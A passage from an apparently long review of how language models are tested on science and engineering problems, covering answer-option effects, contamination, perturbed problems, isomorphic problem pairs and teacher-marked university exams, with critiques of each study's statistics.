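| The question, then the options after the model has reasoned | Matching a finished answer to a list |
| Options that include "none of the above" | Dependence on seeing the right answer |

They converted tests in both directions, keeping the questions and correct answers the same. They deleted the options from multiple-choice tests. To free-response tests they added options from earlier work, which had collected wrong answers from 60 open models as distractors.

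Every model above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when it saw the options before reasoning. Almost every model still scored higher with the options after Raman and colleagues added the benefit of random guessing to its free-response score. The gains were generally largest for reasoning models, which is not surprising, since a model that writes out long intermediate steps has more opportunity to use the options.

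Among reasoning models, however, the three largest gains were in models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly because A_MC cannot exceed 1, so E cannot exceed (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k, which shrinks as free-response accuracy rises. With four options, o3's free-response accuracy of 77% caps its gain at 17 points, and nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. A small E for a strong model therefore does not show that it makes little use of options. The share of missed questions that the options recover is a fairer basis for comparing models of different strength.

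The grading probably makes the gaps look larger than they are. Raman and colleagues used a rule-based grader that rounds the reference to as many decimal places as the model reports. If the reference is 3.14 and the model writes 3.142, the grader marks the answer wrong. With answer options, a model that computes 3.142 and picks 3.14 gets full marks. Such cases should be rare in school mathematics, where most answers are whole numbers, but more common in the economics benchmark, whose answers are often decimals. The researchers do not report how many answers failed for this reason.

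### What a model can do with the options

The simplest use of options is elimination, which was enough to discard two of the four formulas in the earlier stability question.

Options also let a model work backwards by substituting each one into the problem. Engineers compute the friction factor f of a smooth pipe from

1/√f = −2 log₁₀(2.51/(Re √f)),

where Re, the Reynolds number, measures how strongly inertia dominates viscosity in the flow. The unknown f appears on both sides, and no ordinary rearrangement isolates it. Without options, the test-taker has to guess a value, compute a better one and repeat. Suppose Re is 100,000 and the options are 0.012, 0.018, 0.025 and 0.036. For 0.018 the left side is 7.45 and the right side is 7.46, so the answer fits. For 0.025 the two sides are 6.32 and 7.60. A model can answer correctly by checking four numbers, and the method for solving the equation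 never comes into it.

Answer options also let a model check its own calculation. If a unit error gives it 5 seconds when the options run from 0.001 to 0.01, it can detect the error and try again. Without options, it would have submitted the 5. More crudely, it can pick the option nearest to its calculated value. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that a model got right with options and wrong without. Reasoning models had picked the option nearest to their earlier wrong answer in only about 23% of these cases. Small models without reasoning training did so far more often, up to 86% for one version of Google's Gemma 3.

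Finally, the wording of the options can give away the answer. A model given only the four stability formulas would probably pick u Δt/Δx ≤ 1, because it is the one in textbooks. When Raman and colleagues withheld the questions, most models beat random guessing. The best, Qwen3-32B, was 13 points above chance, and every reasoning model beat every model without reasoning training. All but one of the reasoning models scored over 80% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense whose questions normally have two options. Raman and colleagues also cite an extreme case in which Turner and Kurzeja reached almost 80% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a decision tree that did not use the questions.

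Models were best at picking the right answer without seeing the question on tests that people originally wrote as multiple choice. Where options came from collected wrong answers or from a program, models without the question scored only slightly above chance, and sometimes below it. Adding more and harder wrong options helped only partly. Nearly all models were less able to exploit the options in MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU with ten options instead of four, but reasoning models still gained more from them than other models gained from MMLU's easier ones.

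Wording cues do not explain the whole gain. Raman and colleagues subtracted each model's accuracy when shown only the options from its ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. For all but one of the models they could test this way, the result was still higher than the model's accuracy when it had to reason before seeing the options. Elimination, substitution and checking all require the question, so they probably account for the rest of the gain.

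Whether this help is cheating depends on what the test is for. Recognising an answer without being able to produce it is still a form of knowledge, and Mayer counts it as one of the two kinds of remembering. An engineer who picks the right cause of a transformer fault from four candidates knows something useful. But engineers at work usually have to come up with the candidates themselves, and a multiple-choice score overstates how well a model would do that.

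### When the right answer is missing

A model that has worked out the answer should detect when that answer is missing from the options. To test this, Raman and colleagues replaced one option in every question with a statement that no other option is correct. When questions had four options, they replaced the right answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong one in the rest.

Without the question, much of the models' advantage over chance disappeared. Reasoning models had led the others by 12.6 points on options alone, but this lead shrank to 5.3. They chose the placeholder, "none of the above", 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. The other models chose it 30% of the time. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the exercise as a trick question and assumed that the placeholder is the usual answer to those, which may explain why they chose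 it so often.

In a further test, reasoning models first worked on the question alone and then received the altered list. Most scored 2 to 15 points lower than in ordinary multiple choice, and smaller models lost the most. These losses are smaller than the 30 to 40 points lost when the options were removed altogether, but the right answer was missing from the list for only a quarter of the questions. If the whole loss fell on those questions, scores on them dropped by 8 to 60 points.

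A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 recognised 58% of the cases in which no listed answer was right and chose a wrong option in the other 42%. When it chose "none of the above", it was right 85% of the time, so it was not choosing that option indiscriminately. Raman and colleagues regard this as typical of reasoning models, but the detailed results are more mixed. QwQ-32B recognised 36% of the cases, and only 21% of its "none of the above" answers were correct. The test also cannot distinguish between a model that relied on the options and one that miscalculated and found its wrong result on the list.

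### Pairs in which options hardly help

SDABench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, shows that answer options do not always inflate scores, contrary to what the results so far suggest. The benchmark, from Shi, Ren and colleagues' *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), has 6,527 questions about real and synthetic data sets in biology, chemistry, environmental science, geography and physics. Each question has a four-option and an open-ended version with the same data and the same correct answer, so the items are truly paired.

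A program computes each correct answer from the data. It produces most of the wrong options by altering the calculation, for instance by swapping two variables or changing one operation, so they resemble the results of real mistakes. Open-ended answers go through a numerical check with some tolerance, then a text comparison. If these rules cannot decide, GPT-4o grades the answer.

The main results come from 2,400 questions on synthetic data. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3% without options and 66.6% with them. Unaided ability plus guessing would give 68.8%, so its option gain is −2 points. The same formula gives gains between −6 and +5 points for the other 12 models tested as released. The raw difference can be misleading because it includes lucky guesses. Llama 3.3-70B rose from 7.0% to 30.5%, but guessing accounts for nearly all of that increase, and its option gain is almost exactly zero.

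The average conceals large effects in opposite directions, as GPT-5.4's results by type of task show.

| Task | No options | With options | Expected with guessing | Option gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive (summarise measurements) | 94.8% | 93.5% | 96.1% | −3 |
| Inferential (test a claim about a wider population) | 67.3% | 78.5% | 75.4% | +3 |
| Exploratory (search for patterns) | 53.8% | 45.5% | 65.3% | −20 |
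| Predictive (estimate unseen values) | 34.5% | 58.3% | 50.9% | +7 |
| Causal (estimate the effect of an intervention) | 52.8% | 40.8% | 64.6% | −24 |
| Mechanistic (explain the underlying process) | 47.0% | 83.0% | 60.3% | +23 |

Answer options helped most on mechanistic tasks. Without options, a model has to assemble the whole chain of variables and effects itself, while with them it only has to recognise the plausible chain. On exploratory and causal tasks, GPT-5.4 scored lower with options than without them, even before correcting for guessing.

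Shi and colleagues suspect that the options lead models to match surface patterns instead of doing the analysis. They point to Kimi K2.5, which scored 34.5% on open-ended predictive tasks but 25.8%, about chance, when it could see four options. Their explanation is plausible, because each distractor is the result of a nearly correct calculation, and a model that takes a shortcut can't easily tell the options apart. But the open-ended version may also be easier to guess in some cases. One of their question templates asks whether two variables have a significant correlation. If the expected answer is yes or no, a random guess is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time with four options. The numerical check also allows some tolerance, so it could accept an estimate too imprecise to choose between two close options.

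The contrast with EPRI's 17 points suggests that the gain from answer options depends on how the options are written as well as on the model. Options that experts write probably give more clues to the answer than options that a program computes from realistic errors. EPRI also tested different models on different material, so this comparison is only suggestive.

It does allow a rough estimate for the fluid dynamics questions of CFDLLMBench, which have no published open-ended version. The best model scored 92% on them with four options. Without options, it would score about 67% if the option gain were as large as on the power-engineering test, and 89% if there were no option gain. Both figures are far above the 14% for simulation code, so the options could account for some of that gap but not most of it.

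### Questions that cannot lose their options

Many multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", make no sense without their options, so a paired design cannot include them. Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024), in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, went through 41,955 questions from nine existing tests and kept 23,839 (57%) as suitable for use without options. A typical question they kept asks for the value of x << 3 in Python when x is 1. The answer is 8 with or without options, because the expression shifts the binary digits of 1 three places to the left.

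A language model first sorted the questions by whether they could be asked without answer options, then scored them from 1 to 10 for how confidently someone could answer without the options. The second pass was necessary because the first was too strict. Of 100 sampled questions that the first pass rejected, about 40 could have been asked without options, and of 100 that it accepted, about five should have been rejected.

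Conversion can also make a question vague without making it meaningless. The instructions for the second pass give "A 'dished face' profile is often associated with" as an example that deserves a high score of 8 or 9. With four options, one is clearly best. Without them, a doctor might name a facial fracture, a growth disorder or a particular shape of the jaw, and the answer key contains only one of these. A model that gives another good answer will lose the mark, and the resulting drop would look like an option gain even though the vaguer question caused it. The same could have happened when EPRI rewrote its questions, especially since power engineers often ask for the best of several acceptable courses of action.

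Raman and colleagues filtered this collection again, removing questions that contain phrases such as "which of the following" or do not end in a full stop or question mark. About 63% remained. From MMLU-Pro they kept 7,130 of 12,032 questions. They then dropped any question whose correct answer their grading program could not handle, which excluded answers with a reason attached. The measured gains from answer options therefore apply to questions with short, definite answers, and may differ for questions that ask for a judgement or an explanation.

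Some studies avoid conversion by using separate open-ended questions, but then the comparison is no longer paired. *ATMOSSCI-BENCH*, by Li, Deng and colleagues, tests models on graduate-level atmospheric science with 670 multiple-choice questions generated from 67 templates and 391 individually selected open-ended questions. Reasoning models scored between 71% and 89% on the multiple-choice questions, and all models scored below 40% on the open-ended ones. The difference is at least as large as EPRI's, but it cannot count as an option gain because the two sets differ in much more than format. More than half of the multiple-choice questions are about atmospheric motion, while more than half of the open-ended ones are about hydrology, the study of water on land.

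Topic doesn't explain the drop, because hydrology was one of the easiest subjects in the multiple-choice set, where o3-mini answered all 50 questions correctly. Either the open-ended questions are much harder or the answer options helped a great deal, and the study's design can't separate these two explanations.

### When options lower the score

Answer options can also cause a model to miss questions it could otherwise answer. Myrzakhan and colleagues describe models' tendency to favour certain letters, such as A, regardless of content. Raman and colleagues mention several other studies in which multiple choice lowered scores, but set these studies aside because their own aim was to look for inflated scores.

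In their experiments, models without reasoning training first answered a question freely, then saw the options and had to reply with a single letter. When Qwen2.5-32B had reached the right answer, it then picked the wrong letter 67.5% of the time, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did so less than 1% of the time. Qwen's errors seem to come mostly from the reply format rather than the subject, since it had just solved the same problems.

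This setup gave a more reassuring result for most models. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good guide to free-response ability if the model does all its reasoning before it sees the options. This is difficult to arrange with reasoning models, because they start reasoning again as soon as the options appear. The researchers could include Qwen3 models in this test because their reasoning can be switched off.

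### Whether the two formats rank test-takers alike

Multiple-choice questions can overstate every model's ability and still rank the models correctly. On SDABench, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lead in both formats, with the first two trading places. Across the 13 models tested as released, the rank correlation between the formats is 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. Someone who only wants to choose a model would lose little by using the multiple-choice version. But the models on SDABench vary widely, scoring from 5% to 58% on the open-ended questions. EPRI's four models all scored near the top of the scale, and multiple choice could not rank them.

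Educational researchers have compared multiple-choice and free-response tests in people for decades. *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items* (Rodriguez, 2003) combined 56 correlations from 29 studies in which the same people took tests in both formats. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation was close to 1 when the two versions used the same question text, so the formats seemed to measure the same ability. The correlation was lower when the questions differed, particularly when the free-response part consisted of essays.

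This supports using multiple choice to rank students and explains why examiners trust it. Students may still score higher in one format than the other, since a correlation ignores any constant advantage. The finding also may not carry over to models, because the ranking stays the same only if options help everyone by about the same amount. That may be roughly true of students with similar schooling, but models differ a lot in how they use options. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both scored 88% on EPRI's multiple-choice questions, but without the options one scored 67% and the other 52%.

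## The same problem with one thing changed

Removing the answer options changes only one feature of a question. Researchers have tested other suspected causes of failure in the same way, by changing a problem's numbers, rewording it, supplying the formula it needs, or transferring its solution steps to a problem in another science.

### Answers that models may remember

Lecture questions circulate online, often with their solutions, so a model may get one right because its training data contained the answer. Researchers call this contamination. It should raise scores more on textbook questions than on new tasks, and so widen the gap between recall and application.

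*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a search for contamination in MMLU. A scan for matching text flagged 13.8% of 513 sampled questions. The rate reached 66.7% in philosophy, but that is only six questions, because the sample had about nine per subject. The estimated gain in accuracy from contamination was 3 to 5 points, depending on the group of subjects. This is plausible, because memory helps only with questions that the model would otherwise miss. If a model can answer 70% of the questions anyway, remembering 13.8% of the answers adds 0.138 × 0.30, or about 4 points. For the same reason, memory cannot explain most of a score like the 92% on CFDLLMBench's lecture-note questions. Even if the best model had memorised half of the answers, it would still have had to get 84% of the other questions right.

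The same researchers reworded 100 of the questions to refer to their subject indirectly, and six models' scores fell by 7.0 points on average. Scores fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, where the scan had found a lot of contamination, so the models may have memorised the original wording, though indirect references also make questions harder to understand. Another test checked whether models could reconstruct parts of the questions. It flagged 72.5% of questions on average, about five times as many as the text scan. Both methods found the same groups of subjects to be the most contaminated, but they gave different estimates of how much contamination there is.

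Some researchers test for memorisation by altering a problem so that it should be impossible to solve. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) removed the sentence stating what to find from mathematics word problems. Models still gave the expected answer 20 to 40% of the time (36.6% for GPT-4o), and the researchers suspect memorisation. However, the missing sentence is often easy to guess. For example, if a problem gives the price of a pencil and the number bought, the question is probably about the total cost.

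Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied why models can keep much of their accuracy on language understanding tests with all the nouns deleted or the words shuffled. They checked several signs of contamination, including how often the test's text appears in the public training data of two of the models, and found no link between exposure and robustness to these changes. Their strongest evidence comes from 368 new items that none of the models can have seen. They conclude that the models use shortcuts built into the tests. The tests don't cover science, but the result is a good reason not to attribute every surprising success to memory.

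### New numbers

Changing the numbers is a more direct test, because a remembered answer becomes wrong. In the earlier stability calculation, the largest time step was 0.005 s. With a speed of 3 m/s and a cell width of 0.006 m, it is 0.002 s, and a model that still answers 0.005 s is recalling the old result instead of calculating the new one.

In *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate three variants of each of 100 physics problems from university courses and competitions. They tested 15 models and settings from 2024 and 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy was 49 to 79% on the original problems and 22 to 55% on the variants, an average drop of 22.5 percentage points. They attribute the drop to superficial pattern matching.

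However, they counted a varied problem as solved only if the model got all three variants right. If the variants were no harder than the originals and errors fell at random, o3's score would drop from 79% to 0.79³, or 49%. It scored 51%, and every other model beat its own prediction by more. Real errors cluster on the harder problems, so the rule probably lowers scores less than this calculation suggests, but it could still account for much of the drop. Accuracy on single variants would be a fairer comparison with the original problems.

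*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on engineering problems, and its current version covers models from 2026. It contains 150 templates in chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a program that draws realistic values, writes the question, and computes the answer and every intermediate quantity. Three experts per branch checked the templates, solving an example of each by hand before they saw the program's solution. Eleven models then answered 15 versions of each problem without tools.

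The last column of the table shows how often a model would solve all 15 versions if its errors fell at random across the questions. This is its average accuracy raised to the 15th power, an approximation because a partly correct answer earns half a mark.

| Model | Average accuracy | Templates with all 15 solved | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90% | 83% |
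| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 87% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 51% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31% | 4% |

The strongest models solved nearly every problem with unpublished numbers, so they were not reciting answers. They may still have memorised the methods, as students do for an exam. The few errors these models made are spread across the templates almost as evenly as random slips would be. The errors of gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-235B are concentrated in particular templates, which suggests that these two models lack some of the methods.

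Three specialists read each of 137 wrong answers from four models, and their findings are consistent with these results. Calculation slips were the most common fault in all four models. Wrong formulas, wrong set-ups and invented facts were rarer, especially on easy problems, and gpt-oss-20b had the most of them. With the models pooled, each additional intermediate quantity in the solution raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth.

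Gull and colleagues also reworded 275 of the questions while keeping every number, unit and symbol. No model's accuracy changed significantly, and for nine of the 11 models they could rule out a change of more than 5 points. *Brittlebench* (2026) likewise found paraphrases comparatively harmless. Other changes to the surface form of a prompt reduced performance more, and commercial models lost about as much as open ones.

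Random variants can miss the worst cases. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for them with a program that swaps one value or name at a time and keeps the variants on which the model's answer looks least like its own correct answers to the same template. The tests covered seven open models from 2024. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B fell by 9.0% on the variants that the search found and by 2.2% on random ones. Trends were similar on templates from EngTrace. The search does not estimate how often failures occur in normal use, but an engineer relying on a calculation may care more about the worst case than the average.

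All these changes leave the solution method intact. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 hard competition-style mathematics problems in two ways, with one change that kept the old method valid and a harder one that did not. Every model did worse on the harder version. Many errors came from applying a memorised technique without checking whether it still fitted, and showing the model the original problem with its solution could make this worse. A comparable change to the stability problem would be to use the centred scheme, for which no time step is stable. A model that still answers 0.005 s has recalled the formula but missed the condition for using it.

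### EngiBench and its three rewrites

The studies so far change one thing and measure whether the score falls. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also makes changes that should help a model, to find out what it lacks. Its 1,760 engineering problems come from existing tests, university courses and modelling competitions, and are sorted into three levels. The paper's own examples all concern drones.

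A Level 1 problem needs one formula. For example, a drone that draws 200 W for 30 minutes uses 200 × 1,800 = 360,000 joules. Zhou and colleagues call this level "foundational knowledge retrieval", but the problems are closer to routine exercises than to pure recall.

A Level 2 problem needs several steps. For example, a drone flies 6 km at 30 km/h, drawing 180 W on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half. Can an 11.1 V, 8,000 mAh battery power the whole flight? Each half takes 0.1 hours, so the flight uses 21.6 + 18 = 39.6 watt-hours. The battery holds 8 × 11.1 = 88.8 watt-hours, which is more than enough.

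Level 3 consists of 43 modelling-competition tasks with no single correct answer. An example of such a task is designing a city drone delivery system that balances range, payload and cost.

For Levels 1 and 2, a language model rewrote every problem in three ways, and people checked the results. The perturbed version has new wording, new numbers or both. The knowledge-supplied version lists the formulas, constants and unit conversions before the question. The bare-mathematics version removes the engineering. One original problem, for instance, is to estimate the length of a platform 2 m wide that sinks 0.01 m into water under a load of 60 kg. The bare version is "Let x = 60 / (2 * 0.01 * 1000). Find the result."

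Each rewrite is meant to isolate a cause of failure. A lower score on the perturbed version suggests that the model relied on remembered wording or answers. If supplying the formulas raises the score, the model either had not learned them or failed to recall them. A further rise on bare mathematics suggests that the model could do the calculation but had trouble turning the description into equations. Failure even on the bare mathematics suggests a problem with the calculation itself.

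These are the average accuracies of 16 models, the newest of them from 2025:

| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Perturbed | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Knowledge supplied | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Bare mathematics | 89.4% | 79.2% |

The averages hide large differences between models. On Level 2, the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 49% to 37% on the perturbed problems, but scored 54% with the knowledge supplied and 69% on bare mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.2 points on the perturbed version, and the helpful rewrites each raised its score by about 2.5 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that weaker models depend more on surface patterns, and that the main difficulty in engineering problems is translating words into mathematics.

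The perturbed version is a doubtful test of memory because the rewriting model's instructions included "Make the answer as difficult as possible while ensuring that the answer is correct." If the model followed this instruction, some of the 5-point drop on Level 2 comes from harder problems. The 1.4-point drop on Level 1 is small in any case.

The effect of supplying knowledge depends on the baseline. On Level 2, it raises scores by 7.0 points relative to the perturbed problems, the figure Zhou and colleagues give, but by only 2.0 points relative to the originals. The fair baseline is whichever version they added the formulas to, but their data set contains formula-supplied versions of both. Either way, a lack of knowledge that fits on a formula sheet accounts for a minority of the errors.

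In the more recent EngTrace, Gull and colleagues gave three models the governing equations on a subset of 450 questions. The weakest, gpt-oss-20b, gained 6.8 points, partly because it ran out of space less often before reaching an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini changed by less than 5 points either way. Claude had little to gain because it already scored near the maximum, but the result suggests that missing formulas no longer hold back good models on exam-style engineering problems.

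The gain on bare mathematics is the largest and the hardest to interpret. To solve the original platform problem, the test-taker must know that a floating body displaces its own weight of water, write 60 = 1,000 × 2 × 0.01 × length, and rearrange. The rewritten problem leaves only a division. The gain therefore combines the benefit of removing distracting words with the benefit of receiving most of the solution, so it does not show that models know the physics but are confused by the wording.

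On Level 2, the models missed 38.4% of the perturbed problems and 20.8% of the same problems in bare mathematical form. Removing all the engineering content therefore eliminated less than half of the failures, which fits badly with the view that calculation is not the main obstacle. Even on Level 1, the models missed 10.6% of the bare problems, many of which should take only one line of arithmetic. Weak models explain some of these errors. Faulty rewrites or wrong reference answers may explain some of the others, since a language model had to generate thousands of new problems and keep their answers correct.

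On Level 3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash first scored each answer from 0 to 10 on extracting the relevant information, reasoning from engineering knowledge, weighing competing goals and handling uncertainty. People with engineering backgrounds then corrected the scores. Both models were also being tested, but scoring by people alone gave similar results (7.2 instead of 7.1 for GPT-4.1, the best model). The tested models averaged 5.37 on the original tasks and 5.34 on reworded ones, while human solutions averaged 8.73 and 8.74.

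The human solutions to the original tasks were award-winning competition entries, and those to the reworded tasks came from top students, so 8.7 is a higher bar than an ordinary engineer's level. The steady score after rewording is weak evidence against contamination, because the rewording kept all the numbers and solution paths.

One low-scoring answer shows what goes wrong on such tasks. In the problem, weather stations exchange reports by radio. Some stations succeed in only 80% of transmissions, but the design must reach a success probability of at least 97%. The model multiplied four reports by 0.8 to get an average of 3.2 received, and its answer did not include sending reports again. A single report gets through with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96% in two attempts and 99.2% in three. The model would almost certainly have managed this elementary probability in a textbook question, but it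 did not recognize that the task called for it.

### Pairs of problems that share their steps

Supplying a formula is one way to test for missing knowledge. Another is to keep the reasoning the same and change the knowledge. *ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) does this with 144 isomorphic pairs, which are pairs of problems from different sciences that have the same solution steps but no shared knowledge. If a model solves one problem and fails the other, the failure should come from the knowledge rather than the reasoning.

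Their main example pairs a physics problem about a gas with a chemistry problem about an acid. In the physics problem, 2.0 mol of an ideal gas at 300 K fills 49.2 litres, and the solver must find the pressure. The solver recalls PV = nRT and computes 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2 = 1.0 atm. In the chemistry problem, a weak acid has a concentration of 0.10 M and an acid constant Kₐ of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the solver must find the pH. The solver recalls pH = −log √(KₐC) and gets 2.87. In both cases the solver recalls a formula, substitutes the values and computes the answer.

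The two problems match less closely than the definition suggests, because one needs only multiplication and division, while the acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm. A model that is bad at logarithms would fail the acid problem even if it understood the chemistry.

Abdaljalil and colleagues built the pairs by taking problems mainly from GPQA, SciBench and MMLU and having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write partners in another science. Three language models, including Claude, rated each candidate for matching logic, separate knowledge, equal difficulty and completeness. Of 429 candidates, 217 passed, and balancing the subjects left 144. Two annotators with PhD-level training then rated 50 candidates. Where they agreed, they judged about 94% of the pairs the models had accepted to be sound.

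One of the paper's sample pairs is flawed. The first problem gives the mean and standard deviation of people's oxygen intake and asks for the probability that the average of 47 people falls in a certain range. Its answer, 0.6247, is correct. The second, a "chemistry" problem, asks the same about the average concentration of 36 salt solutions and lists the same answer. But its range runs from 2 standard errors below the mean to 1.29 above it, so the answer should be about 0.878. The 0.6247 seems to have been copied from the first problem. Both problems also require the same knowledge, the central limit theorem and the normal distribution, and differ only in their setting.

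Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to measure what a model gains from reasoning. In two of their five comparisons, they ran the same model, Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.0 Flash, with reasoning on and off. In the others, they compared a reasoning model with a different, non-reasoning model, such as o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini.

A gain is a problem that the reasoning version solves and the ordinary one misses. Let k₁ be the number of pairs with a gain on the first problem only, k₂ the number with a gain on the second only, and k_both the number with a gain on both. The measure is

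p_know = (k₁ + k₂)/(k₁ + k₂ + k_both).

Among pairs with any gain, this measure is the share where only one problem improved. Better reasoning should help with both problems because they share their steps, while better retrieval of facts might help with only one.

| Comparison | First only | Second only | Both | p_know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini against GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 11 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, on against off | 12 | 5 | 2 | 89% |
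| Gemini 2.0 Flash, on against off | 7 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| QwQ-32B against Qwen2.5-72B | 11 | 3 | 4 | 78% |
| All | 41 | 22 | 6 | 91% |

Reasoning helped in 69 pairs, and in 63 of those it helped with only one of the two problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that on short science problems, reasoning works mainly as extended retrieval of knowledge and does little for the logical procedure.

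### How one-sided gains arise by chance

Whether 91% is high depends on what p_know would be if knowledge had nothing to do with it. The following calculation is not in the paper by Abdaljalil and colleagues. Suppose that gains strike problems independently, each with probability g, like random slips that happen to go away on a second attempt. A pair then has a gain on exactly one problem with probability 2g(1 − g) and on both with probability g². The expected measure is

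p_know = 2g(1 − g)/(2g(1 − g) + g²) = 2(1 − g)/(2 − g).

At g = 0.05 this is 1.90/1.95, or about 97%. The actual g is 5.2%, since the table contains 41 + 22 + 2 × 6 = 75 gains out of 1,440 chances (five comparisons on 288 problems). Pure chance would therefore produce a higher p_know than the 91% the study found, so that figure alone is not enough to distinguish missing knowledge from run-to-run noise.

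Given each comparison's own rate of gains, chance would produce only about two pairs with a gain on both problems, but there were six. This hints that some gains do carry over between problems with the same steps, which, if anything, goes against the paper's conclusion. However, four of the six come from comparing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, and those two models differ in more than reasoning.

The formula also makes a low p_know hard to get. If a model solved 60% of the problems without reasoning, and reasoning corrected all its errors, g would be 0.4 and p_know would still be 1.2/1.6, or 75%, because the model often had only one of the two problems wrong without reasoning. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is an upper bound on the role of knowledge.

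The paper's statistics for the two models with a reasoning switch also look like noise. Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems only with reasoning on and 20 only with it off. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the counts were 8 and 9. We would expect nearly equal gains and losses if the switch mattered little and some answers changed from run to run. A simple control would be to run the same model twice with reasoning off and compute p_know from the second run's "gains". If that also came out above 90%, the measure would give no information about knowledge.

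*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related prompts from outside science that people find easy. Among the 12 best models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its group. In 61 to 85% of the groups with any failure, models failed only one prompt. All four prompts need much the same ability, which suggests that a model could improve on the one prompt it failed without any difference in knowledge.

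The problem format adds to the noise. In 103 of the 144 pairs (71.5%), the questions are multiple choice with four options. A model that guesses independently each time has a 3/4 chance of being wrong without reasoning and a 1/4 chance of being right with it, so 19% of its guesses would count as gains. Guessing on about a quarter of the problems would produce a gain rate of 5%. Defective items such as the salt-solution problem also raise p_know. If the reference answer to one problem in a pair is wrong, correct reasoning never counts as a gain on it, so the pair can hardly ever show a gain on both.

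Another weakness is that 77% of the model calls across all the tests in the study returned a usable answer. Most of the rest hit a length limit, which affected the reasoning versions more. Qwen3-32B lost 88 of its 288 answers with reasoning on and 86 with it off. Recomputing p_know for the three main comparisons on usable answers alone lowered it only from 95.3% to 94.4%, but this does not remove the problem of chance.

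The models are small or old by current standards, and some of their scores look odd. o3-mini got 37% of the problems right, against 62% for GPT-4o-mini, with 16 gains and 87 losses. It also scored 60% on the MMLU science questions, against 79% for GPT-4o-mini. But o3-mini was the best model on the fluid dynamics questions of CFDLLMBench, at 92%, so a fault in extracting its answers seems at least as likely to explain its low scores as poor knowledge of basic science.

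Gull and colleagues' results on engineering problems, which come from newer models, suggest a different role for reasoning. Switching reasoning on at medium effort raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy by 11.8 points, while supplying the equations had hardly any effect. Without the added reasoning, most of its wrong answers were calculation slips. With it, the model's correct answers contained about half as many flagged arithmetic errors. For this model on this kind of problem, writing out more steps seems to have prevented mistakes in working through the solution, and difficulty recalling formulas was not the main limit on accuracy. A weaker model such as gpt-oss-20b, which did gain from the equations, may be closer to what Abdaljalil and colleagues describe.

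## University exams marked by teachers

Most of the studies so far used a program or another model to check final answers. A teacher marking an exam also reads the working, gives partial credit for a sound method with a small mistake in it, and can compare the total with the marks of students who sat the same exam.

Marking the working as well as the final answer can change a score a good deal. *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023) reports that an early ChatGPT got 14 of 30 questions right (47%) on a mechanics final. The author then read the solutions as an instructor would. On a third of the questions, the final answer was a poor guide to the working. Five wrong answers came only from numerical slips and would have earned substantial partial credit, while five right answers rested on flawed reasoning and would have lost marks.

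### Learning by heart and proving

*SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024) contains 154 questions from ten computer science exams at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The lecturers, who had generally written the questions themselves, marked seven models' answers as they would a student's. Claude 3 Opus earned 59.4% of the marks and GPT-4V 58.2%, against a student average of 45.3%. The other five models scored below the student average.

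In several exams, the models easily answered questions that students can answer by memorizing the lectures, even very specific ones about the design of particular neural networks. An exception was the human–computer interaction exam, where a good answer depended on how the lecturer had taught the subject. The exam on the theory of computing consists mostly of proofs, and only GPT-4V and Claude passed it. Many of their proofs still failed, sometimes at the same point as the students' proofs. Models also failed at simple tasks such as counting the words in a text. When asked whether a statement was true and why, they often answered "true" and repeated the statement.

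Dinh and colleagues give no separate scores for memory questions and proofs, so this contrast rests on the lecturers' remarks. The lecturers' difficulty ratings complicate it, because Claude and GPT-4V beat the students by the widest margin on the questions rated hard. One explanation the researchers offer is that some easy questions come back every year and students practise the solutions, so the students' scores on those questions may partly reflect recall.

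When physics exams at Durham University became open-book because of the pandemic, staff adapted the questions, which then required less factual recall. *Exploring Durham University Physics exams with Large Language Models* (2023) compared scores on exams from before and after the change. The researchers expected a marked drop, but GPT-4's scores fell only slightly. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 did clearly worse on exams from later years of the degree.

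### Multiple choice and written answers in 50 courses

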